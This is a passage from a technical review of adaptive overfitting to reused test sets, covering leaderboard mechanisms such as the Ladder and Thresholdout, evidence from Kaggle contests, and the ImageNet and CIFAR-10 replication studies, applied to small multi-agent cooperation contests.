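With 10,000 yes-or-no items, 95% confidence and a step of about 0.05, the Ladder's formula limits the error to 0.14 for 20 submissions and 0.16 for 1,000. If organisers release every score exactly, counting the possible histories gives limits of 0.09 for 20 submissions and 0.68 for 1,000. The Ladder's guarantee is therefore weaker for 20 submissions and becomes stronger only after about 50.

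A suitable step is hard to choose before a contest starts, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically. It calculates s, the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new submission's scores and those of the team's previous best. The new score must beat the old one by more than s/√n. This is roughly a significance test at the 15% level, but Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because a submission that depends on earlier scores breaks the test's assumptions.

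In Blum and Hardt's simulation, this version withstood the majority-vote attack. The Ladder revealed nothing about random lists that didn't set a new record, so the attacker had to build its vote from the few that did. Each record also made the next less likely, so the number of records grew only logarithmically with the number of submissions.

Blum and Hardt then replayed a real Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, in which 200 teams had made 1,830 submissions. The public leaderboard had used 3,600 test items and the private one 8,400. Under the Ladder, the top ten stayed almost the same. Two entries swapped places on the private leaderboard, and three changed order on the public one, but the differences were not statistically significant. However, Kaggle's own leaderboard had shown little overfitting in this contest. The replay is therefore good evidence that the Ladder does little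 harm to an accurate ranking, but the evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the simulation.

### Limits on any method

Adding simple noise lets organisers answer roughly n² adaptive submissions accurately. A more complex method in Dwork and colleagues' 2014 paper could in principle answer a number nearly exponential in n, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes that describe each test item.

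*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer much more than n³ adaptive questions from n samples. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to the order of n², so adding simple noise to the answers is already close to the best that any efficient method can do. Both results rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse.

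Their proofs describe an attacker who knows the source of the test items but not which items the organisers drew. The attacker bases the questions on a fingerprinting code, which film distributors can use against piracy. Each buyer's copy carries different marks, and even if several buyers mix their copies, the marks identify at least one of them. Similarly, accurate answers to about n² questions identify one hidden test item. Hardt and Ullman's attacker removes that item from later questions and starts again, which takes about n³ questions for the whole test. Steinke and Ullman's code identifies nearly all the items in about n² questions in total. The attacker can then ask a question on which these items are unrepresentative, and the method will answer it wrongly.

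The results apply only if the number of possible test items is very large compared with n. If an organiser's source could produce only eight kinds of co-player, and the test included each many times, the test would represent the source well and leave little to overfit. Real teams also know less than this attacker, and the theorems show how the limit grows with n but don't give its value for a test of 12 scenarios.

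The Ladder avoids these limits because it estimates only the best score so far, not every submission's score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) argues that this works less well when a leaderboard has several notions of best. Suppose three agents score (0.9, 0.1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9) on two substrates. The first agent is best on the first substrate, the second on the average of the two, and the third on the second substrate. If users can weight the substrates freely, all three agents set records and the leaderboard has to reveal something about each.

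Allouah and Duchi prove that, at a fixed accuracy, the test size needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches the order of √k, the size generally needed to answer k adaptive questions. Only on the order of log k criteria are needed to reach that point. The problem is much milder if the leaderboard ranks agents on one criterion at a time. With four substrates and a step of 0.05, such a leaderboard can make at most 81 releases, compared with 21 for a single total.

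They also attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router, a random rule that assigned each question to one of two models. The attacker used the leaderboard's feedback to select routers, then combined them by majority vote. In one version, the leaderboard released a total score only when it set a new record. In the other, it released a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one.

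The final router ranked first on the reused questions in 95% of trials with the task scores and 49% with totals alone, averaged over the benchmarks. It never ranked first on held-out questions. A minimum step helped. On one benchmark, requiring an improvement of more than half a percentage point cut the rate from 56% to 8% with totals, but only from 93% to 67% with task scores. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

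### Small tests and extra accounts

The Ladder has a further weakness when the test set is small. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, studied biomedical contests, where the data may come from only a few hundred patients. Their attack builds a model one feature at a time. The entrant submits a separate model for each feature and keeps the last feature that produced a new score. The entrant then tries adding each remaining feature to the model, again keeps the last one that produced a new score, and repeats this step.

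They tried this on simulated data with 120 cases and 1,000 features, none of which was really related to the outcome. Leaderboard scores were based on about a third of the cases. After ten rounds, the model's leaderboard error was about 0.4, but they expected its error on the final test to be close to 1, about the same as always guessing the average. Ten rounds take 9,955 submissions, so a limit of a few dozen submissions would stop this attack.

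As a remedy, Chaibub Neto and colleagues replaced the exact score with the average score over a few bootstrap samples (random samples drawn with replacement from the test items). Averaging over ten samples left enough noise to hide which feature had produced the new score, but averaging over 1,000 did not. An entrant could still remove the noise by submitting the same model many times and averaging the scores, so organisers would have to reject duplicates.

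Teams can also weaken the Ladder by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test set needed for the Ladder's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts a team uses. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that runs a separate Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so it doesn't have to assume that each team has only one account.

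Blum and Hardt left testing in a live competition for future work. Chaibub Neto and colleagues planned to use their versions in the DREAM challenges, a series of biomedical contests, but their published tests used simulated and existing data. None of these papers reports a live contest that used Thresholdout or the Ladder.

### Tests with 12, 51 and 10,000 units

The table applies each method to tests of three sizes, assuming that the contest allows 20 submissions and that scores fall between 0 and 1. The first three rows give the scale of the Laplace noise. The other rows give the proven upper bounds on error at 95% confidence.

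| | 12 scenarios | 51 scenarios | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on a single score, ε = 1 | 0.083 | 0.020 | 0.0001 |
| Noise on each of 20 scores, total ε = 1 | 1.67 | 0.39 | 0.002 |
| Noise on each of 20 scores, total ε = 0.1 | 16.7 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| Error limit, submissions fixed in advance | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Error limit, one yes-or-no answer per submission | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
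| Error limit, Ladder with the best step | above 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Error limit, Thresholdout with a budget of one | above 1 | above 1 | above 1 |

With 12 scenarios, one score at ε = 1 has noise of about 0.083, which is tolerable. Sharing the same ε among 20 scores raises the noise to 1.67, more than the whole range of scores, so the feedback is useless. Even ε = 1 gives weak protection, because the limit on average inflation, e^ε − 1, is then 1.72, which also exceeds the range of scores. At ε = 0.1 the limit is meaningful, but a single score already has noise of 0.83.

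If the leaderboard is public, every team's submissions use up the same ε, because everyone can see all the scores. Fifty teams with 20 submissions each would need 1,000 noisy scores. With a total ε of 1, the noise on each score would be 0.1 even with 10,000 items. Organisers would also have to limit scores to between 0 and 1 before adding noise. The Melting Pot contest's scale did not have these limits.

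The error limits are worst cases, and real errors are usually much smaller. Even so, only the 10,000-item test has limits tight enough to be useful. Its tightest limit with feedback comes from telling teams only whether each submission beat a score set in advance. Twenty such answers can form about a million different sequences, few enough to keep the error on this test within 0.03.

In a contest with few scenarios, even honest teams would soon use up Thresholdout's budget. Suppose an agent's scores vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the contest has 12 public and 12 hidden scenarios from the same source. An agent that has fitted neither set would still have about a 75% chance of showing a gap between its average public and hidden scores larger than the threshold of 0.04 that Dwork and colleagues used. With 51 scenarios in each set, the chance would be about 50%.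 Teams would use up the budget even faster if the hidden scenarios were harder than the public ones, because Thresholdout can't distinguish a distribution gap from overfitting.

For 20 equally good and independent versions with the same standard deviation, the self-adjusting Ladder would use a step of about 0.12 on 12 scenarios and 0.06 on 51. A team with 12 scenarios would often see no change after a real improvement of 0.1. The Ladder would also leave most of the inflation from luck in the best version's score, because it releases the actual score of any version that beats the previous best by more than the step. By a rough calculation, it would reduce the inflation on 12 scenarios only from 0.16 to 0.12.

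### What counts as one item

Before using any of these methods, organisers have to decide what counts as one test item. The smallest option is a single episode. A contest that runs 20 episodes of each of 12 scenarios then has 240 items, and releasing 20 scores at a total ε of 1 requires noise of only 0.083 per score. But this protects only the random events within a single episode. A turn-taker with a period of 170 steps has that period in all 20 episodes of its scenario, so replacing it changes all 20. Because ε grows in proportion to the number of items that change together, it is 20 for the whole scenario, which is no real protection.

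Treating the scenario as the item solves this problem unless the same co-player appears in several scenarios. If four types of co-player each appear in three of 12 scenarios, replacing one type can move the average by 0.25. To protect the type at ε = 1, organisers would need to add noise of 0.25 if they release one score, or 5 to each score if they release 20.

Whether organisers should protect the scenario or the co-player type depends on what the score is meant to predict. The scenario may be the right item to protect if the score is meant to predict how an agent will behave in new combinations of familiar co-players. To predict behaviour with unfamiliar kinds of co-player, organisers need to protect the type, which leaves the 12-scenario test with only four items.

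## What 120 Kaggle competitions show

The theory's worst cases require an entrant who deliberately seeks a misleading leaderboard score. To find out how much ordinary entrants overfit, Roelofs and colleagues examined Kaggle's archive of past contests. They found little sign that public scores were inflated compared with the final ones, although Blum and Hardt had noted in 2015 that many posts on Kaggle's forums complained of this. However, the contests that Roelofs and colleagues set aside as exceptions are the ones most like a cooperation contest.

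### A natural experiment

Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public and a private part and scores every submission on both. The public score minus the private score therefore estimates the adaptivity gap, with some chance error. Kaggle releases all the items together, without the answers, and entrants submit predictions for every item. They shouldn't be able to tell which items count towards the public score.

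The estimate assumes that entrants learned nothing from the private items. Entrants had those items without the answers and could in principle have adapted their models to them, but Roelofs and colleagues assume that this was rare and made little difference.

Kaggle had 1,461 active and completed contests when Roelofs and colleagues did their study. They kept the classification contests that had at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline and a scoring metric that at least ten contests used. This left 120 contests, dating from 2010 to 2019. The last column of the table counts the contests they list as exceptions because the public and private scores clearly disagreed.

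| Metric | What it measures | Contests | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of items labelled correctly | 34 | 5 |
| AUC | chance that a positive case gets a higher score than a negative one | 40 | 6 |
| MAP@K | how near the top of a ranked list the right items are | 17 | 3 |
| Log-loss | how well stated confidence matches yes-or-no outcomes | 15 | 1 |
| Multiclass loss | the same, for more than two categories | 14 | 4 |

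Choosing popular contests suits the question because more submissions mean more chances to overfit. The sample has no contests in which entrants predict a quantity, such as a price, or play a game.

### All submissions, the top tenth and a test against chance

Roelofs and colleagues examined the accuracy contests most closely, because accuracy is the only one of the five metrics whose expected chance error can be calculated from a total score alone. They first plotted every submission's private score against its public score. Without overfitting, the points should lie near the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. If overfitting were widespread, later submissions would improve on the public items but not on the private ones. In 33 of the 34 contests, the line of best fit was close to the diagonal.

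One of these contests, on recognising spoken words, had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items. With so many more submissions than items, the worst-case bound for adaptive entrants sets no useful limit on the error, yet public and private scores stayed close. They also stayed close in the contest with the most submissions, 35,247, which was about predicting voting outcomes. How surprising this is depends on the size of its test. Roelofs and colleagues report about 249,000 items in each part in the main text, but 696 in the appendix. If all 35,247 entries were equally good and independent, luck alone could raise the best score by about 0.4 percentage points on the larger test and 8 points on the smaller one.

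An average over all submissions could hide overfitting among the leaders, who have usually adapted most. Roelofs and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the 10% of submissions with the highest public accuracy. In two of the four largest contests, the public and private scores still roughly matched. In the spoken-word contest, the top entries did slightly better on the private items. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, their public scores were about 1 point too high, at accuracies of around 55%. Some of that gap may not come from adaptation, because choosing entries by their public scores favours those that were lucky on the public items.

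The third level of analysis calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as each one observed. It keeps a submission's total number of mistakes fixed and assumes the test is divided at random. Suppose a test has 500 public and 500 private items, and a submission makes 90 mistakes on the public part and 110 on the private part. Its accuracies are 82% and 78%. A random split would produce a gap of at least 4 points about 13% of the time, so the p-value is 0.13. If chance were the only cause of the gaps, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

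Only some contests came close to this pattern. In the four largest, small p-values were most common among the top 10% of submissions, less common among all submissions, and least common among teams' first submissions. Adaptive overfitting would produce this order, since a team's first submission can't depend on earlier scores. But the calculation treats each submission as if it had its own random split, when they all share one. Also, with nearly 200,000 test items, as in the insurance contest, even a gap too small to matter in practice gives a tiny p-value.

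Roelofs and colleagues conclude that overfitting "did not pose a significant danger" in the most popular accuracy contests. One of the paper's peer reviewers suggested a summary that fits the results better: there is strong evidence that overfitting occurred, and it was mild.

### The exceptions

In most of the accuracy contests, the average gap between public and private scores was within 2 points in either direction. Roelofs and colleagues identified five contests with larger gaps. The table's last column gives the standard error of the gap for an entry that is 80% accurate, assuming the items are independent.

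| Contest | Submissions | Public items | Private items | Problem | Chance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot surface detection | 1,574 | 852 | 853 | split not random | 1.9 |
| Decoding brain recordings | 4,507 | 1,745 | 2,313 | only 7 people | 1.3 |
| Detecting text in images | 1,185 | 90 | 210 | small test | 5.0 |
| KaKR machine-learning month | 3,307 | 209 | 209 | small test | 3.9 |
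| Sentiment of reviews | 3,528 | 400 | 100 | small test | 4.5 |

Averaging over thousands of submissions doesn't remove this chance error, because all are scored on the same split. If the private part happens to have harder items, nearly every submission scores lower on it. In the contest with 100 private items, an average gap of 4 or 5 points would be unsurprising even if no entrant had seen a score.

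For the brain recordings, 1.3 points is far too low an estimate of the chance gap. The 4,058 test recordings came from only seven people, and the organisers put different people in the public and private parts. If accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the split was three people against four, the chance gap would be at least 7.6 points, however many recordings each person supplied.

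In the robot contest, entrants had to identify a floor surface from measurements of a robot's movement and orientation. The floor sloped in some places, so the orientation gave an unintended clue. To weaken it, the organisers cut the recordings into short sequences and assigned separate sequences to each part. As a result, the two parts had different distributions.

For these reasons, Roelofs and colleagues don't count the five contests as examples of adaptive overfitting. They add that the gap shrank among the very best submissions, which should show the most adaptive overfitting. Some entrants may still have overfitted because, as they point out, a very small test makes it easier to work out which items are public and fit them.

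Another reviewer of the paper by Roelofs and colleagues objected to setting such cases aside. The reviewer argued that dividing brain recordings by person is a realistic test because a working system will be used on new people, and that a random split would make the system look better than it is. In the reviewer's experience, adaptive overfitting is a particular problem when the two parts of the data are similar but don't quite come from the same source.

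The researchers also explained the gaps after the fact, by looking for defects in the contests that had shown them. Other contests may have had the same defects without showing a gap. One contest in the appendix by Roelofs and colleagues had only 50 public and 50 private items and received 1,770 submissions, yet it is not among the exceptions.

In most of the 14 exceptions under the other four metrics, the organisers divided the test data by date or by person, or released it in stages. One exception is the cervical cancer screening contest in which the log-loss attack from *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* succeeded. The study therefore set aside at least one clear case of fitting to test data through leaderboard feedback.

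All five accuracy exceptions had fewer than 10,000 test items, counting both parts. So did seven or eight of the other 27 accuracy contests with known sizes, depending on which figure is right for the voting contest. None of the contests with larger tests had a large average gap. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, though they say a reliable recommendation would need broader research. Smaller tests gave mixed results, so using fewer than 10,000 examples does not necessarily lead to overfitting. The guideline also applies only to roughly independent examples. Ten thousand recordings of the same seven people would not meet it, because their effective sample size is small.

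### Why leaders fall when the private scores appear

Kaggle users call the change in rankings at the end of a contest the "shake-up". Noise alone can cause a large shake-up when many teams have similar scores, so a large one doesn't prove overfitting. For this reason, Roelofs and colleagues studied scores instead of ranks.

Suppose 200 teams submit one entry each, so no team has adapted to the public scores. Their true accuracies are around 80%, with a standard deviation of half a point. The public and private parts of the test set have 6,400 items each, which adds an independent chance error of about half a point to every score. On average, the public leader will score about 1 point lower on the private part and finish around 30th there. Across all 200 teams, the average difference between public and private scores is zero.

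*MS MARCO* (2021) repeatedly resampled the test queries from a leaderboard for search systems to see how stable the ranks were. The top public entry's rank varied more on 45 private queries than on the 5,793 public ones. With the same kind of relevance labels as the leaderboard, the entry ranked third or fourth on average on the private queries, depending on the metric. A fall of two or three places on so few queries is weak evidence of overfitting.

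Noise can also be larger than the differences that decide a prize. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, studied eight Kaggle contests on medical images. They compared the spread of the differences between public and private scores with the winner's lead over the entry at the top-10% mark. The spread was larger than the lead in five contests and smaller in two. In the remaining contest, on outlining collapsed lungs in scans, private scores were lower than public ones by more than the winner's lead. Varoquaux and Cheplygina call this overfitting, but note that differences between the data sets can also cause a systematic shift.

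### Later evidence from contests

Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, looked at the whole Kaggle archive. For each contest, they took the absolute difference between every participant's public and private scores, divided it by the range of public scores, and averaged the results. Apart from a few extreme contests, the average was about 5–10%. This isn't an estimate of overfitting, because absolute differences include chance variation in both directions, and one very bad submission can widen the range and so shrink every scaled difference.

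The extreme cases mostly involve small or changing data. A brain-tumour contest had only about 310 samples, and its scores were hardly better than chance. In the Optiver contest, teams predicted the closing prices of stocks. The public score came from a fixed test set, while the private score came from real trading after submissions closed. Public scores improved steadily while private scores barely moved. Teams may have overfitted to the public test set, but the market may also have changed.

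The M5 contest, on forecasting sales at the retailer Walmart, shows how feedback can make a distribution gap worse. Bönisch and Losaria report that many top teams improved their public scores by multiplying their forecasts by a factor such as 1.02 or 1.05. The teams expected sales to rise in June, as in earlier years, but the trend did not hold in June 2016. Some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply, while others who had avoided the multipliers rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. The public test covered many products but only one 28-day period, so if each period counts as one test example, the teams had tuned their forecasts to a single example.

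Records from individual entrants show the process more directly. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) compares how one entrant's changes affected public and private scores in a contest on measuring muscles. When the entrant changed how models were blended, the two scores moved in the same direction in 19 of 21 cases. For 20 small corrections made late in the contest, they did so only 9 times, about what coin tosses would give. The corrections that the entrant kept, the best of about 20 tried, improved the public score by 0.00921 but made the private score worse by 0.00025. The late gains were therefore almost entirely luck, while much of the earlier work brought real improvement.

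*Towards impactful challenges* (2023) describes another contestant, whose program searched for a lucky score by submitting slightly altered entries five times a day, the most the platform allowed. This contestant came first on the public leaderboard and seventh on the private one. *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology* reports a much larger fall in a small contest to predict the virus status of head and neck tumours. The public leader had a perfect AUC of 1.0 but came last on the private leaderboard with 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5.

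*Challenge design roadmap* (2024) attributes the near disappearance of leaderboard overfitting to the final test on fresh data. That test protects the final ranking, but Roelofs and colleagues found that public scores were accurate too. The final test can affect public scores only indirectly, by giving teams a reason not to tune their submissions to the public leaderboard.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), a position paper mostly by Kaggle staff, accepts that overfitting was not the main problem. It gives priority to leakage, meaning clues to the answers that entrants should not have. In a contest on detecting alien radio signals, for example, the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so entrants could predict the answers from the timestamps. Comparing public and private scores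 won't reveal a leak that affects both equally.

### Contests with a dozen to fifty scenarios

A cooperation contest with 12 to 50 scenarios has far fewer than 10,000 test units, even if it runs many episodes of each scenario. The brain contest likewise had thousands of recordings from only seven people. Organisers may also deliberately choose hidden co-players that make the hidden scenarios different in kind from the public ones. The reassuring result from the large Kaggle contests therefore doesn't apply here.

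But the excluded contests don't show that small contests overfit, either, because their gaps could have come from chance or from how the organisers divided the data. The contest with 50 public and 50 private items had no large gap. With so few test units, it is hard to tell whether anyone has overfitted.

With the earlier figure of 0.3 for the standard deviation between scenarios, an agent's average on 12 feedback scenarios typically differs from its average on 12 sealed ones by about 0.12 through chance alone. Choosing the best of 20 equally good versions inflates the feedback average by 0.16, which is only slightly more. A single team's scores therefore can't show whether inflation of this size occurred. With 51 scenarios in each set, the chance gap falls to 0.06 and the inflation to 0.08, so the inflation does less harm but is no easier to detect.

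*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that public scores in the execution track of a recent contest for AI agents did not predict hidden performance. The public leader fell from 72.73 to 45.45, while two other teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64. These scores are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the test had 11 tasks and that the leader solved eight in public and five in the hidden phase. With two independent sets of 11 pass-or-fail tasks, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 21 points, so a fall of 27 is weak evidence of overfitting. In the planning track, the average score fell by 11.3 points, but harder hidden tasks could explain a fall that many teams share.

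Game-playing contests present another obstacle because they have no private score to compare with the public one unless the organisers keep a separate set of opponents. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes Kaggle's Game Arena, which tests AI models at chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of persuasion and deception. The Werewolf leaderboard ranks models by a rating based on their games. None of the Kaggle analyses described here compares public and private scores for games.

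Organisers of a small contest can still use Roelofs and colleagues' comparison of each team's first submission with its later ones, scoring the submissions on both the feedback and the sealed scenarios. Averaging over many teams reduces the noise, but less if the teams have built similar agents.

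## New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and why reuse did little harm

For almost ten years, researchers compared their models on the same test images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures. They published their methods and scores, so each group could build on what had scored well before. If this reuse had caused severe adaptive overfitting, the models should do much worse on new images. Recht and colleagues built new test sets and found that every model they tested scored lower, but the ranking barely changed. A later study traced most of the drop on ImageNet to a flaw in how Recht and colleagues had chosen the new images.

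### Rebuilding the tests

CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten categories, such as frogs, trucks and ships. Its creators took them from a larger collection called Tiny Images and paid students to check the labels. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier paper by the same team, explains that Tiny Images has much more specific labels than CIFAR-10. The team could therefore give its new test set the same categories as the original and a matching mix of specific labels within each. Two of the researchers, both graduate students, did the labelling, and the final set had 2,000 images.

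For ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the team collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at grids of 48 images and select those that showed a given category. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easily people recognise it. The grids included some of the original test images, so the team could estimate their selection frequencies too. For each category, the team then chose ten new images whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as the originals, for a total of 10,000.

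The team tested models from about a decade of research, using published code and pretrained models where they could. Nobody had tuned these models to the new images.

### Lower scores in almost the same order

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives some examples.

| Test | Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Fall (points) | Old rank | New rank |
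|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

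The drop in accuracy on ImageNet is equivalent to about five years of progress. By a looser measure, which counts a model as right if the correct label is among its first five guesses, the best model of 2018 fell from 96% on the original test set to 90% on the new one. The best entry in ImageNet's own contest had reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014.

A straight line predicts the new accuracies well from the old ones:

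CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet. An ImageNet model that scored 10 points higher than another on the old test therefore scored about 11 points higher on the new one.

### Why a slope above 1 matters

Suppose researchers raise a model's accuracy from 70% to 80%, but 4 of the 10 points come from fitting the old test images. On an equally difficult new test, the model would gain only 6 points, so the slope of new-test accuracy against old-test accuracy would be 0.6. Later models have usually been through more rounds of tuning, so adaptive overfitting should make gains on the new test smaller than gains on the old one. Recht and colleagues found that gains were larger on the new tests. CIFAR-10 also takes less compute to experiment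 with than ImageNet and has probably seen more tuning, yet its slope is steeper.

They acknowledge that if reusing the test set lowered every model's score on the new set by about the same number of points, the slope would not show it. Only a sealed set from the original source could rule this out.

Another gap follows from a simple model that they use to explain the straight lines. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

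accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Suppose the new images are just as varied but harder, so the value in the outer brackets falls by 0.5 for every classifier. A classifier with 90% accuracy falls to 78%, and one with 98% falls to 94%. The stronger classifier's lead grows from 8 points to 16, a slope of about 2, without any overfitting. Now suppose that 2 of the stronger classifier's 98 points came from fitting the old images, so its true accuracy was 96%. It would score about 89% on the new test, and the slope would still be 1.4. A slope above 1 therefore does not rule out moderate overfitting when the new test is harder, especially if scores are close to 100%, as they are on CIFAR-10.

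### A flaw in the new ImageNet test

The choice of images made a large difference. Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, with stricter rules about selection frequency. They measured an average selection frequency of 0.71 for the original test images.

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
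|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the originals | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 |

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matched set was harder than the original. It should have been about as easy, since workers selected its images slightly more often.

The problem was that, with only about ten workers per image, some images got a high selection frequency by luck. This happened more in the Flickr pool, which contained many doubtful images, than in ImageNet, whose creators had already removed most of them. If one image from each source has a measured frequency of 0.75, the Flickr image probably has the lower true frequency.

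Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. These coins match the rigged ones on the recorded flips, and only new flips would show that they land heads half the time.

They also give a formula for the simple case where the pool's true frequencies follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If n workers judge each image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set follows the intended distribution, and the rest follows that of the unfiltered pool. With α and β both 2, the share that follows the intended distribution is 71% with ten workers and would be 91% with forty.

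To measure the effect, the researchers had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. The earlier data showed the same bias. When the researchers repeated the matching with five workers' votes per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

They then reweighted the new images to match the originals on the new measurements, which reduced the average fall from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements based on forty votes are still somewhat noisy, and accounting for that noise with a statistical model reduced the fall to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

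Adaptive overfitting could explain some of the remaining 3.6 points, but so could other differences between the images. For example, some workers select images more readily than others, and the correction does not account for this. Standards may also have changed over the years. Both sets of images had passed the later screening, but only the original images had also passed the first one.

The correction also weakens the argument from the slope, which fell from 1.13 in their data to 1.01 ± 0.09. At the lower end of that range, a 10-point gain on the old test would bring a 9.2-point gain on the new one. The corrected results still count against severe overfitting, but they are compatible with a small amount.

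Contest organisers could easily repeat the mistake when choosing new co-players. Suppose a baseline agent averages 0.6 on the old scenarios, and the organisers want new ones of the same difficulty. They build a large pool of candidates on which the baseline's true scores average 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2. They test each candidate for a few episodes, which gives a standard error of 0.1, and keep those where the baseline scored about 0.6. If both the true scores and the errors are normally distributed, the baseline's true average on the chosen scenarios is 0.56. Every agent might then score about 0.04 lower on the new scenarios, even if nobody had overfitted to the old ones. The organisers could detect this by rerunning the baseline on the chosen scenarios with new episodes.

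### Rankings last better than scores

*ImageNot* (2024) tested whether progress on ImageNet carries over to very different images. It built a data set about the same size as ImageNet but with entirely different categories, using images collected and labelled automatically from the web, and trained well-known model designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% for AlexNet to 60% for the best designs, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, so the best accuracy was about 1.5 times AlexNet's on both data sets.

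The models had to learn the new categories, so this experiment tested their designs rather than the finished models. A finished model might still be overfitted to ImageNet's test images. But if researchers had chosen designs mainly because the designs happened to suit those images, the ranking should have changed.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists overfitting among the common criticisms of benchmarks. In a short essay about the book (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, same title), Hardt argues that benchmarks have worked mainly as a way to rank models. Rankings often hold on new data, but accuracies do not, even when the data sets are similar. This limits the use of a cooperation score as evidence of safety, because a safety claim usually depends on how well an agent behaves, not only on whether it beats other entries.

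Hardt also warns that this stability may not extend to language models. They train on large parts of the web, so one model may do better than another because it has seen more material like the test. A replication such as *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) therefore has to account for prior exposure to the questions as well as adaptive overfitting. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it.

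### Large tests and similar models

ImageNet's size may explain much of why reuse did little harm, and a contest with a dozen scenarios lacks that protection. Researchers usually reported ImageNet scores on 50,000 images. If 1,000 equally good models had independent errors and 75% accuracy, choosing the best would inflate its score by only about 0.6 points. Deliberate tuning could inflate scores more, but the effect of selection alone is tiny compared with the 26 points between AlexNet and the best model in the table.

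Real models also make many of the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compared every pair of 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

Similarity between models reduces overfitting because two models' scores can differ by chance only on images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. For an average pair, these make up 15% of images, compared with 38% if the models' errors were independent. By a rough calculation, this reduces the inflation from choosing the best of several equally good models by a little over a third, from 0.6 points to 0.4 in the example above.

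The researchers express the benefit as the number of models that a test can support. With 50,000 images and submissions fixed in advance, the standard calculation allows about 257,000 models before the risk that any score is wrong by more than 1 point exceeds 5%. Taking similarity into account allows about four times as many. For the same number of models, however, it reduces the error by only a few per cent, because the error grows very slowly with the number of fixed submissions. A stronger assumption, that all models get the easy images right and make independent mistakes on the others, raises the limit to about 100 million.

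Successive versions from one team can be even more alike. In an automated search for CIFAR-10 model designs, where each choice depended on earlier results, 20 randomly chosen designs averaged 96.8% accuracy and agreed on 97.5% of images. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 94%.

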